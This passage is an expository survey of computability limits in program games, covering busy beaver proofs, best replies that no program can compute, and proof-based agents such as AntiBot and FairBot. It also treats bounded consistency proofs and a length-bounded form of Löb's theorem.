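Only 13 machines needed their own proofs, about one in 14 million. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern, but only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, and each repetition takes more than eight billion steps. Skelet #17, the last to be solved, transforms a list of numbers in a complicated way and would halt if the list ever reached a certain form, which it never does. The whole argument is written in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, so trusting it doesn't depend on someone having read thousands of lines about one machine.

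The title of Calude and Stay's paper, "Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt," fairly describes this population. The initial simulations identified all but 183 of the 48 million machines that halt. Hard machines would probably be even rarer in a random draw from the full 16.7 trillion tables, because a machine that loops early leaves many entries unused and so represents many different tables.

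Five states are very few, though, and the method does not decide every machine with six. Blanchard and colleagues count about 33 billion six-state machines after removing duplicates. When they wrote, about 1,214 were still undecided after automatic methods and about 2,000 individual proofs. That is a tiny share, but the busy beaver number depends on every machine.

At least a dozen of the remaining machines appear to be hard for mathematical reasons. The best known is Antihydra. It starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces an even x by 3x/2 and an odd x by (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If each new number were equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the others, the chance of this ever happening would be about 10 to the power of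 minus 224 million, given how far people have already followed the sequence. But nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts, and the rule resembles the Collatz problem, which mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

Some six-state machines pose a different difficulty. They halt, but only after far too many steps to simulate one by one. The current record holder's running time is too large to write even as an ordinary tower of exponents. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the sixth value, though they note that similar expert predictions about earlier values were wrong.

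A program for a famous open problem can be small. One Turing machine with 25 states halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Someone designed it to do this, and it is only one of an enormous number of 25-state machines.

### Programs that people write

Unlike someone filling in a table at random, a programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to expect it to end, and the reason is often simple. For example, if x is a whole number, a loop that subtracts 1 from x as long as x is positive must end, because x gets smaller each time and the loop stops at zero. A quantity like x is called a ranking function. Automatic termination provers search programs for ranking functions. To show that a loop never ends, they can look for closed sets like those used to prove that many five-state machines never halt.

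The yearly Competition on Software Verification tests such provers on a shared collection of C programs. A prover may answer "unknown", and a wrong answer loses far more points than a right one earns, so developers have an incentive to build provers that answer "unknown" when in doubt. Because people select the programs as test cases, a prover's success rate on them does not estimate how well it would do on software in general.

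Of these populations, the programs people write most resemble the agents in a program game. Someone designs such an agent to choose an action, and it earns nothing by running forever, so its designer has good reason to include a deadline or limit its search. The remaining difficulty is how much computation it takes to find out which action the agent chooses, which none of the theorems about random programs measure.

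The theorems have some bearing on agents that read each other's code, because Valmari's hard cases are programs that respond to a prediction about themselves. Whether an agent will meet such a program depends much less on how common such programs are among all texts than on whether some opponent would benefit from submitting one.

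## Best replies that no program can compute

In matching pennies, one player benefits from submitting a contrary program. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the sides agree, the mismatcher gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. As in other program games, the players submit programs that read each other's code. Suppose the matcher has found a program B that always halts and plays a best reply to every opponent, which here means showing the same side.

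### An opponent built from the best replier

The mismatcher can use B to write a program E, which works in three steps:

1. Construct E's own text, e, by quining.
2. Run B on e.
3. Output tails if B outputs heads, and heads if B outputs tails.

The second step always ends because B halts on every input, so E halts too. When B and E meet, B receives e as its input, which means that E has run exactly the computation that determines B's action. The two sides differ and B loses. So B doesn't play a best reply to every opponent, and since B could be any program that always halts, no such program does. (An agent that tries to predict its own decision faces the same construction, with one program in both roles.)

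This works in any game where B's player has no action that is a best reply to everything the opponent might do. For every action B could take, the opponent then has some action against which B would have done better with a different one, and E takes that action. If the player does have an action that is always a best reply, a program that always takes it is a best reply to every opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that action is defection, so DefectBot is such a program.

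DefectBot still isn't always the best program to submit. Against CliqueBot it earns 1, while a copy of CliqueBot earns 2. A best replier chooses the best action given its opponent's action, but a player in a program game also has to consider how the opponent responds to the program's text. No program is the best submission against every opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for a reason unrelated to computability. For any program P, there is an opponent that defects if it reads exactly P's text and cooperates with every other program. P earns at most 1 against this opponent, while a program with different text that always defects earns 3.

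E is easy to beat for anyone except B. Its move doesn't depend on its actual opponent, so it always shows the same side, and one of the two programs that do likewise beats it. As with the halting theorem, each B has its own E.

E becomes stronger if, instead of running B, it runs whatever opponent it has just read and then shows the opposite side. This one program defeats every matcher that always halts. That is consistent with the earlier argument that no single question defeats every tester, because "what will this program do against me?" is a different question for each opponent. However, if the opponent tries to run the new version in return, neither program ever finishes.

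### Rational players as machines

Economists came to these constructions by asking what a rational player is. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1988) explored what it would take to model rational players as computing machines. In the first part, published a year earlier, Binmore had observed that one could easily name ten rival notions of equilibrium, each with serious arguments for it, and that the confusion was worst for games in which a player's moves reveal information to the others.

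In a passage quoted by Barasz and colleagues, Binmore argues that a rational player must be able to exploit bad play. He compares a player who can only handle opponents who reason as it does to a bridge expert who usually loses and blames the others for playing incorrectly. Binmore also suggests that machines could exchange their code numbers before the game. A machine that exploited every kind of bad play would have to be a universal best replier, and no such machine exists for matching pennies.

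*Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (Anderlini, 1990) models players as Turing machines that receive all the relevant information and then play a one-shot game. It proves that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice.

Anderlini showed that the result still holds when opponents that exist only to confuse B are excluded and the only machines allowed are economically optimising ones. Matching pennies makes this easy to believe, because E's action is simply the best reply to B's. No two fixed actions in this game are best replies to each other, so two deterministic programs can never both play best replies, however much they can compute.

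Anderlini also develops a model of knowledge in which the problem arises because it is impossible to always decide whether a player is rational. Rice's theorem gives a similar result. Whether a program plays best replies to a given set of opponents depends only on its outputs, so if some programs do and others don't, no program can always tell which do.

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, examined when rational play remains possible between two agents that use computable algorithms. The algorithms are common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows both, knows that the other knows them, and so on. If the games are restricted to a natural class of solvable games, and the opponents to those whose algorithms are themselves rational, an agent can act rationally and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other domains (combinations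 of games and opposing algorithms), but each needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

A coordination game illustrates why no program that always halts is rational in every domain. Two players each choose left or right, and both get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Given any program B that always halts, let E be the program that runs B on E's own text and chooses the other side. E makes the same choice against every opponent, say left, so B chooses right when it reads E. Now take the domain that contains only E and the program that always chooses left. Both are rational there because both always choose left, but B isn't, because it fails to match E.

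A player can rely on such a domain only if it knows that the opponent belongs to it, which can be undecidable even when the domain consists of fairly simple programs. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* generalises CliqueBot to programs that recognise their "kin" as well as exact copies, where a tester can decide which programs are kin to which. No such program can determine for every opponent whether the opponent is another kinship-recognising program of the same type.

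### A fixed opponent with no computable best reply

So far, the opponent has needed to read or contain B's code. In a repeated game, an opponent that sees only past moves can use a single fixed strategy to which no program can play a best reply.

Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, show that in a large class of discounted repeated games, where later rounds count for less, some strategy that a Turing machine can carry out has no best reply that a Turing machine can carry out. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is in this class. They started from earlier models that treated players as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and no tape. If an automaton can carry out a strategy, an automaton can also carry out some best reply to it. Finding that reply may take more than an automaton, but Nachbar and Zame point out that a Turing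 machine can always do it.

Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, use long-run average payoffs instead of discounting. In their construction for the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, player 2 uses a strategy S that starts by cooperating and treats rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as tests. In test number t, player 1's move counts as an answer to the question of what program number t outputs when it runs on its own number. Cooperating is the right answer if the output is 0, and defecting is right if the program halts with any other output. If the program never halts, either answer is acceptable.

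S cannot compute all the right answers at the time of the tests, so it checks player 1's answers afterwards. In round T, it runs the first T programs for at most T steps each and compares any results with player 1's earlier moves. Once it finds a wrong answer, it defects forever.

The best reply is to answer every question correctly and defect in all other rounds. The tests become too rare to affect the long-run average, so player 1 averages 3 per round, the highest payoff in the game. After S finds a wrong answer, player 1 can get at most 1 per round.

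But no program answers every question correctly. Let Q be any program that plays as player 1. Since S is also a program, some program, number k, takes an input n, simulates Q against S to find Q's answer to question n, and outputs 0 if Q defected and 1 if Q cooperated. Program k always halts. If Q defects on question k, program k outputs 0 on its own number, so Q should have cooperated. If Q cooperates, program k outputs 1, so Q should have defected. S eventually detects this wrong answer, or has already found an earlier one, and Q's average is at most 1.

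This time one opponent really does defeat every program, which is possible because an infinitely repeated game has room for infinitely many questions.

Dargaj and Simonsen also prove that, in a two-player game, the opponent has a computable strategy with best replies but none that is computable exactly when the player's highest payoff in a single round is above the player's minmax payoff. The minmax payoff is what the player gets by replying as well as possible to the opponent's most damaging action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma these payoffs are 3 and 1. In matching pennies both are 1, because the matcher can win whichever side the opponent shows. So every computable strategy in repeated matching pennies has a computable best reply, which is to run the opponent's strategy on the moves so far and match the result. E could defeat B in the one-shot game because it had B's code, but the opponent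 in the repeated game sees only past moves, so it cannot run the program that is predicting it.

Infinite repetition can also rule out a best reply for reasons unrelated to computation. Suppose player 2 defects until player 1 first defects, in round t. From then on, player 2 defects in every round whose number is a multiple of t + 1 and cooperates in the rest. If player 1 keeps defecting from round t onwards, player 1's average payoff is 3 − 2/(t + 1). Player 1 can always raise this average by waiting one more round before first defecting, but never defecting gives an average of 0.

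How much a program loses by not playing a best reply depends on how the payoffs from different rounds are combined. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, the rounds after the 1,024th carry only about 0.003% of the total weight. A program that stores the first 1,024 moves of a best reply therefore loses almost nothing, although nobody may know what those moves are. With long-run averages, a finite list of moves doesn't help. Dargaj and Simonsen credit Knoblauch with the first such result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Fortnow and Whang with a polynomial-time strategy to which no computable reply is even approximately optimal in the long run.

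A player has little apparent reason to use S, since it earns that player nothing against the best reply. Dargaj and Simonsen can build the tests into an equilibrium in which both players normally cooperate and average 2, but then player 1's strategy can't be computable. Against any program, the strategy with tests eventually defects forever, so a player who expects to face programs would do better to leave the tests out.

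### Who has time to run whom

In the one-shot game, E has to run B to the end and then choose an action, so it needs more time than B. Suppose instead that every opponent must act by a deadline, and that B has enough time to simulate any of them up to that deadline. B can then see what each opponent does and play a best reply to it. E is no longer a threat, because it can't finish running B before the deadline.

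If the opponent has more time than B, their positions are reversed. If both have the same amount, neither can complete a step-by-step simulation of the other, so any prediction has to come from a shortcut, such as a proof about the other's code. Shortcuts can also let a slower player win. If B spends a billion steps on irrelevant arithmetic and then always outputs heads, a slower opponent that notices this can predict heads without running B.

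Under a strict deadline, finishing one step late is very different from finishing just in time. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) instead let payoffs shrink gradually as a player computes. A player who takes t steps keeps a share (1 − δ)ᵗ of the payoff, and δ can differ between players. In their example, both players' payoffs halve after a second, but one player's computer performs a million operations per second and the other's performs a trillion. The second player's δ is a million times smaller, so the faster computer has the same effect as greater patience.

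In matching pennies, a mismatcher who tosses a coin wins half the time and spends almost no time computing. Running B guarantees a win, but the payoff halves after one second, so running B is better than tossing a coin only if it takes less than a second. In that time, the slower computer can run about a million steps and the faster one about a trillion. If B runs on the slower computer, it can't protect itself by computing for longer than its opponent is willing to wait, because its own payoff would disappear first.

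Unequal computing power also matters when the best reply is computable. In Fortnow and Santhanam's factoring game, Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. In traditional game theory, Bob always wins because he can search until he finds them. In practice, Alice can choose a number too large for him to factor. Fortnow and Santhanam prove that if each player's discount rate is at most a polynomial function of the other's, an equilibrium in which Alice wins exists exactly when factoring is hard on average for numbers she can generate quickly. Losing this way is probably a greater concern for a bounded player than undecidability.

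### Whether the opponent gains by it

The theorem proves that a program that defeats B exists, but not that anybody would submit it. In the coordination game above, E chooses the side that B doesn't, so both players get 0 and the player who submitted E loses as much as B's player does.

When the players agree about which outcome is best, restricting them to computable strategies may even help them. Anderlini (1995), in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games*, studied one-shot games of this kind in which the players can first exchange messages that don't affect their payoffs. He allowed only computable strategies and required an equilibrium to withstand small computable disturbances. The only pair of equilibrium payoffs that meets these conditions is the best one for both players.

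In games where interests partly conflict, an opponent can take advantage of a best replier without predicting anything. For example, suppose two drivers are heading towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. If one driver, B, is known to play best replies, the opponent can submit a program that always goes straight. B reads the program, correctly predicts what it will do, and swerves, which is the best reply. The opponent still gets its favourite outcome, with a program that takes one step to run.

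### Tossing a coin

In matching pennies, B can avoid certain defeat by tossing a coin to choose heads or tails. E can read B's code but can't predict the toss, so B wins half the time whatever E does. The randomness has to come from outside the code, because if B used a pseudorandom generator with its starting value written into the program, E could reproduce every choice.

The blog post *Game Theory vs The Halting Problem* (2016) describes the proof of the halting theorem as a game of this kind, between a tester and a program that tries to make it wrong. The game has no equilibrium if both sides make fixed choices, but it has one if both toss coins. The post then discusses a randomising tester that would answer "yes" with exactly the probability that a program halts. No such tester exists, at least if the tester itself must halt with probability one. A program that uses no randomness halts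 with probability 0 or 1, so the tester would have to be right about it with probability one. We could then simulate the tester on all possible coin results until one answer had a probability above one half. This would give us a deterministic halting tester, which is impossible.

So tossing a coin protects B but doesn't help it predict. B also gives up what Binmore wanted from a rational player. Against an opponent that always shows heads, a best replier wins every time, while a coin-tosser wins only half the time.

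A program can partly combine the two. Let B simulate its opponent for m steps. If a deterministic opponent has chosen an action by then, B plays the best reply, and otherwise it tosses a coin. This B always halts. It beats every deterministic opponent that decides within m steps and wins half the time against those that take longer to choose. E falls into the second group, because running B takes it more than m steps. In other zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the coin toss can be replaced with the random mix of actions that guarantees the player the most. (Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that randomise where a fixed answer would contradict itself, offer programs that predict each other a more general solution.)

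Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, show that a game may have no Nash equilibrium when computation, including randomising, lowers players' payoffs. Suppose each coin toss in matching pennies incurs a small fee. Whatever the opponent does, always showing one of the two sides wins at least as often as tossing, and it avoids the fee. Neither player would therefore toss in equilibrium, but matching pennies has no equilibrium without randomising, so this version of the game has none.

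Against S in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even a program that tosses coins has zero probability of answering every question correctly. Suppose the probability were positive. Then some finite list of results for the first tosses would raise it above two thirds. A deterministic program could start from this list, find for each question an answer that the randomising program gives with probability above one third after those tosses, and give that answer. Every wrong answer has probability below one third, so the deterministic program would always be right, which is impossible.

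Faster hardware doesn't help either. S needs only about T² steps in round T, and it defeats every program, no matter how much time that program has. But a bounded player may never reach the mistake the proof guarantees. If program k, which simulates Q, is 1,000 bits long, then k is around 2^1000 in a standard numbering, and test k happens in round 2^k.

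## Predicting one's own decision within a budget

An agent that has to act by a deadline only needs to know whether a program halts within some number of steps T, not whether it ever halts. This question is decidable, because one can run the program for T steps and see. But no method is much faster than this for every program, and an agent that asks the question about itself has to finish answering it before it acts.

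### Halting before a deadline

A small change to the proof of the halting theorem shows why there is no general shortcut. Consider the question of whether a program halts within T = n³ steps when it runs on its own text, where n is the length of that text. Suppose a tester H always answers correctly and takes at most T/2 steps on all sufficiently long texts. Let D be a program that runs H on whatever text it receives, loops forever if H outputs "yes", and stops if H outputs "no". We then add comments to D until its text is long enough that H takes at most T/2 steps on it and D's few other steps fit within the remaining T/2.

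When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops before step T if H outputs "no". H is wrong in both cases, so no tester this fast is always right.

The proof of the time hierarchy theorem uses the same idea to show that programs with sufficiently more time can solve problems that programs with less time cannot. The obstacle therefore depends on the time available, and anyone with enough time to simulate D for T steps will find out whether it halts by then.

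Many individual programs do allow a shortcut, like the matching-pennies player that spends a billion steps on irrelevant arithmetic and then always outputs heads.

### An agent that runs itself

An agent that simulates its own run from beginning to end before acting will never act. If the run took t steps, the simulation would have to go through all t, and the agent would need at least one more step to act. Then t would be at least t + 1, which is impossible. The simulated agent also begins by simulating itself, and so on without end.

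A time limit ends the regress but doesn't let the agent predict its own decision. Suppose the agent simulates itself for m steps and takes a default action if the simulation hasn't reached a decision by then. The real agent can't act until it has finished simulating m steps, which takes at least m steps. The simulated agent is under the same constraint, so it is still undecided when the simulation stops. The real agent therefore always takes its default action, however large m is.

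We have just worked out in a few sentences what this agent does, without running it. A proof can be much shorter than the run it describes, so an agent that wants to predict itself has a better chance if it looks for a proof. Whether it succeeds depends on what it does with the proof.

### AntiBot

Duclaux and colleagues describe a contrary program, AntiBot, that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot itself defects. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. We can work out its action in four steps:

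1. Suppose that a proof of at most k symbols shows that AntiBot defects. The search covers every text of that length, so AntiBot finds the proof and cooperates. But the proof system is sound, so AntiBot must also defect. It takes only one action, so there is no such proof.
2. The search therefore finds nothing, and AntiBot defects.
3. The statement "AntiBot defects" is true, but it has no proof of at most k symbols.
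4. The statement does have a longer proof, because AntiBot's run is finite and a complete record of the run can serve as one.

With a budget of 1,000 characters, AntiBot tests about 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts, and the record has to include every test. Much shorter proofs exist, but none fits within the budget.

AntiBot can't find the argument above, even though it takes only a few lines and works for any k, because the argument assumes that the proof system is sound. Assuming consistency would be enough, because if AntiBot cooperated, the record of its run would prove this, and the system would prove both that AntiBot cooperates and that it defects. But PA cannot prove even its own consistency. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so the argument goes through there, and the proof hardly gets longer as k grows. An observer who uses PA+1 can therefore easily predict an AntiBot that searches for proofs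 in PA. But this observer has no short proof of what an AntiBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 will do.

Raising the budget doesn't help AntiBot either. With a budget of 2k, it can find proofs it couldn't find before, but it is a different program, and it can't find a proof of at most 2k symbols that this new program defects.

The problem arises because AntiBot does the opposite of what it proves it will do. When an agent instead does what it has proved it will do, the proof can be self-fulfilling. For example, FairBot(k) cooperates if it finds a proof within budget k that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot(k) can cooperate through such a self-fulfilling proof.

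### Proving that a search found nothing

A successful search produces a proof that anyone can check. Showing that a search failed requires a separate proof, called a failure certificate, that the statement has no proof up to the given length.

A failed search does not always have a certificate within the same budget, so an agent may need a larger budget to know that its own search failed than it needed for the search. AntiBot is an example. Its search fails, and a certificate of that failure within the same budget would let it prove, within k symbols, that it takes its default action, which is to defect. We have just shown that no such proof exists.

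The obstacle here is the length of the proof that an agent has to look for. A certificate of k² symbols would be tiny compared with a record of the search, and someone who already had it could check it fairly quickly. But an agent that tries texts one by one would need a budget of k² to find it. For k = 1,000, raising the budget from k to k² increases the number of texts from about 10^2,000 to about 10^2,000,000.

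Agents much less perverse than AntiBot may also need failure certificates. DBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study, simulates its opponent against DefectBot. It cooperates if the opponent defects in that simulation and defects otherwise. DefectBot never cooperates, so FairBot(k) finds no proof that it does and defects against it. DBot therefore cooperates with FairBot(k).

To cooperate in return, FairBot(k) needs a proof of at most k symbols that DBot cooperates. But DBot cooperates only because FairBot(k)'s search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. So FairBot(k) would have to prove, within budget k, that its own search with budget k finds no such proof.

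For this, FairBot(k) must prove both that DefectBot defects and that there is no short proof that DefectBot cooperates. The second part requires showing that the system has no proof of a contradiction in roughly k symbols. Nobody knows whether FairBot(k) can show this within its budget. If it can, FairBot(k) and DBot both cooperate and get 2 each. If it can't, FairBot(k) defects and gets 3, while DBot cooperates and gets 0.

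Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with its own copy, and determined the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on whether such certificates fit. No theorem supports either answer, so in their tables they assume that the certificates don't fit and label this a convention.

A program's designer can sometimes avoid the problem. Another of the twelve, CupodTrollBot, defects against one particular program and cooperates with all others. It identifies that program by searching for a proof that the opponent's program is the same. This search fails against FairBot(k), which again needs a failure certificate before it can cooperate. If CupodTrollBot compared the two texts directly, as CliqueBot does, FairBot(k) would need only a short proof that they differ. Both programs would then cooperate for large enough k.

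Barasz and colleagues dealt with the version of this problem without length limits by letting an agent use PA+1 to prove that searches in PA fail. An agent with a budget could also use two systems. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget, but that is true only of programs like theirs, which all use one system. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it can prove that PA has no proof of a contradiction with up to n symbols by substituting n into the general statement, which takes very few symbols. An agent that uses PA+1 can therefore give short proofs that its searches in PA fail, but proving that its searches in PA+1 fail is no easier than before.

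### How long a proof of limited consistency has to be

Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols in a given system ends in a contradiction. The bounded consistency problem is to find the length of the shortest proof of Con(n) in that same system. The statement is short, because n takes only about log n digits to write. A proof that checks every text of at most n symbols grows exponentially with n, so the question is how much shorter a proof can be.

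According to *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016), Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that may depend on the system. Friedman did not publish his proof, and Pudlák published similar estimates in 1986. The argument uses a sentence that means "I have no proof of at most k symbols". AntiBot's prediction about itself is such a sentence, because AntiBot defects exactly when no proof of at most k symbols shows that it does.

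If there were a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects, the system could verify that proof and conclude that AntiBot cooperates. This would take at most about kᶜ symbols, for some fixed c, and produce a contradiction of about that length. So there is a short proof that Con(kᶜ) implies that AntiBot defects. If Con(kᶜ) had a proof much shorter than k symbols, combining the two would give a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects, which we know doesn't exist. Any proof of Con(kᶜ) therefore needs nearly k symbols, so any proof of Con(n) needs about n^(1/c).

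This guarantee can be very weak. Duclaux and colleagues proved that c = 16 is enough to verify proofs in their system, which is PA with symbols for the two actions. With c = 16 and n = 10¹⁶, the argument guarantees only about ten symbols. A smaller c would give a better bound.

Friedman asked whether the system also has proofs of Con(n) whose length is at most polynomial in n. Pudlák showed that it does for a wide class of systems, including PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. A common way to prove that a system is consistent is to define truth for all its formulas, show that the axioms are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, and conclude that no proof ends in a falsehood. PA can't prove its own consistency this way because it can't define truth for all its own formulas. But a proof of at most n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and PA can define truth for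 those. The definition and the rest of the argument can be written in a number of symbols polynomial in n.

Pudlák also found tighter bounds for proofs that may use Rosser's C-rule, which lets one name an object after proving that such an object exists, instead of repeating its description each time.

| Setting | Shortest proof of Con(n) is at least | and at most |
|---|---|---|
| PA or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, standard rules | n^ε | a polynomial in n |
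| Systems with finitely many axioms that can encode finite sequences, with the C-rule | a constant times n/(log n)² | a constant times n |

These bounds don't settle whether a proof of about n symbols is enough for FairBot(k) and DBot. Even an upper bound of a constant times n wouldn't settle it, because a proof of 2n symbols would already be over budget.

The lower bounds nevertheless show that some certificates are too long for anyone to write down. Timothy Chow asked on a mailing list for logicians about the claim that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, replied with Pudlák's bound of n/(log n)², which comes to about 2⁹⁸⁰ symbols if we ignore the unknown constant. Much less is known about exact lengths in systems that mathematicians actually use. *774: Goedel's Second*, a post on the same list that discusses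 the 1979 manuscript, calls the status of such results "rather unclear", particularly for hard numbers.

### Certifying failures in a stronger system

An agent may also have to show that an opponent with a stronger proof system found no proof. Pudlák conjectures that this can require much longer proofs. If T proves that S is consistent, he expects that S has no polynomial-length proofs that T cannot derive a contradiction within n symbols. If he is right, an agent that uses PA would need a budget that grows faster than any polynomial in n to certify the failed searches of an agent that uses PA+1.

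This conjecture will be very hard to prove because it implies that P ≠ NP, the best-known open conjecture in computer science. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the same for "no" answers. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, with n counted as the size of the question, is a problem in NP, because the proof itself is the certificate. Failure certificates concern this problem's "no" answers. Pudlák shows that if NP and coNP were the same class, a single theory S would have polynomial-length proofs of limited consistency for every consistent theory T of the kind he considers. His conjecture therefore implies that NP ≠ coNP, which in turn implies that P ≠ NP.

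However, PA can certify some stronger systems with short proofs. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, add to PA a statement called slow consistency, which involves a function F that grows so fast that PA cannot prove that the computation of F(x) halts for every x. Slow consistency states that whenever the computation of F(x) halts, a certain part of PA, which gets larger with x, is consistent. PA cannot prove this statement, so adding it makes the system stronger. Yet PA can prove, with proofs of length polynomial in n, that the stronger system has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. The paper also shows that this method fails if one adds the ordinary consistency of PA instead, so the conjecture about PA+1 remains open.

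### Acting without an answer

A bounded agent can't wait for these questions to be settled, so it stops searching when it reaches its limit and takes the default action in its code. Critch and colleagues regard this as a key feature of bounded rationality, and point out that doing nothing or putting off the decision is also an action.

The choice of default can matter a lot. CUPOD(k) ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. Against DefectBot, CUPOD(10) finds no proof, so it cooperates and gets 0 while DefectBot gets 3. With a budget of a billion symbols, CUPOD finds the proof and defects, and each player gets 1.

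FairBot(k) instead defects by default. If the proof system is sound, FairBot(k) never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, and CUPOD(k) never defects against one that cooperates. But when the search is inconclusive, CUPOD(k) can cooperate with a defector, and FairBot(k) can defect against a cooperator.

An opponent can exploit CUPOD(k) by having a program that is too long to analyze within the budget. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves. If that statement has to quote the opponent's program in full, a version of DefectBot with more than k symbols of useless code has no proof of defection within the budget, so CUPOD(k) cooperates with it. Extra length hurts a cooperative program facing FairBot(k), which defects if the program is too long to verify. People writing programs to face FairBot(k) therefore have a reason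 to keep them short and clear, and Critch and colleagues consider such incentives for legibility one of the attractions of this kind of agent.

Since the default is part of the code, other agents can take it into account. To prove that an agent will take its default action, they have to prove that its search fails, which is easier if their budget is much larger than the agent's. For example, if CupodTrollBot searches with budget k and FairBot with budget K, Pudlák's polynomial upper bound ensures that FairBot finds a proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails when K is a sufficiently large polynomial in k, and both programs cooperate. The outcome is uncertain only when K is too small relative to k. A designer who wants others to be able to rely on an agent's default action therefore has a reason to give the agent a small budget.

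The designer could also submit the certificate along with the program, so an opponent only has to check it. An opponent that receives no certificate and can't find one may still assign a probability to the search failing and act on that probability.

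## Cooperation by proofs of limited length

FairBot(k)'s action is easy to work out against a simple opponent such as CooperateBot, which ignores its input and always outputs C. A proof that CooperateBot outputs C is short, so FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates unless k is very small. FairBot(k)'s action against its own copy is harder to work out, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does.

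If k is too small for any useful proof, both copies defect. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, they cooperate, though most people expect them to defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument. Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% predicted defection after around five minutes of discussion in small groups.

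The usual reasoning is that both copies defect because each waits for the other. To cooperate, the first needs a proof that the second cooperates, which seems to require a proof that the second finds a proof that the first cooperates, and so on without end. Neither program has an instruction to go first, so both searches would reach their limit without finding a proof.

A proof of that form would never end, but FairBot(k) checks every text of up to k symbols and accepts any valid proof, whatever its form. For large enough k, a short proof exists, and the two copies cooperate. The proof relies on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

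### Löb's theorem

Recall that □p is the arithmetical sentence "p has a proof". Löb's theorem applies to PA and any system that extends it:

*If ⊢ □p → p, then ⊢ p.*

By Löb's theorem, a system proves □p → p only for statements p that it also proves, even though □p → p means only that p is true if the system proves it. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, it is true", PA would also prove the hypothesis, even if it were false.

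Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which p is 0 = 1. Then □p → p amounts to "there is no proof of 0 = 1", so a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

Barasz and colleagues applied Löb's theorem to a FairBot with no limit on proof length, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". PA proves □p → p, because a proof of p makes FairBot cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves p, so the copies cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

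Two FairBots with different code also cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". From the two programs' code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A. Any proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so PA also proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves both A and B.

Nobody can run this FairBot, because no program can search infinitely many proofs and then report that it found nothing. Barasz and colleagues expected versions limited to proofs of bounded length to behave the same way, and Critch proved that FairBot does.

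### The theorem with limits on length

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, such as "two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate", and a computable budget f(k). Suppose the system proves, for all k at once, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols:

⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then there is a threshold K such that the system proves p(k) for all k > K.

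This requires f(k) to grow fast enough. A proof about a particular k has to contain k, which takes about log k digits. The argument also has to prove that certain proofs exist. Let E(n) be a number of symbols that is enough, for any statement with a proof of at most n symbols, to prove that such a proof exists. The condition is that f(k) outgrows E(c log k) for every constant c.

For the proof, choose a smaller budget g(k) that outgrows log k, while E(g(k)) stays far below f(k) for large k.

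1. **The diagonal sentence.** By the diagonal lemma, there is a statement ψ(k) that is provably equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". A single proof of fixed length establishes this equivalence for all k.
2. **Combining proofs.** Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Applying the equivalence to this k costs about log k more symbols. Together they prove "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
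3. **Proving that a proof exists.** To get p(k) on its own, we must also prove that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. By supposition it does, so E(g(k)) symbols are enough. The whole proof of p(k) then takes about g(k) + E(g(k)) + log k symbols, which is less than f(k) once k is large.
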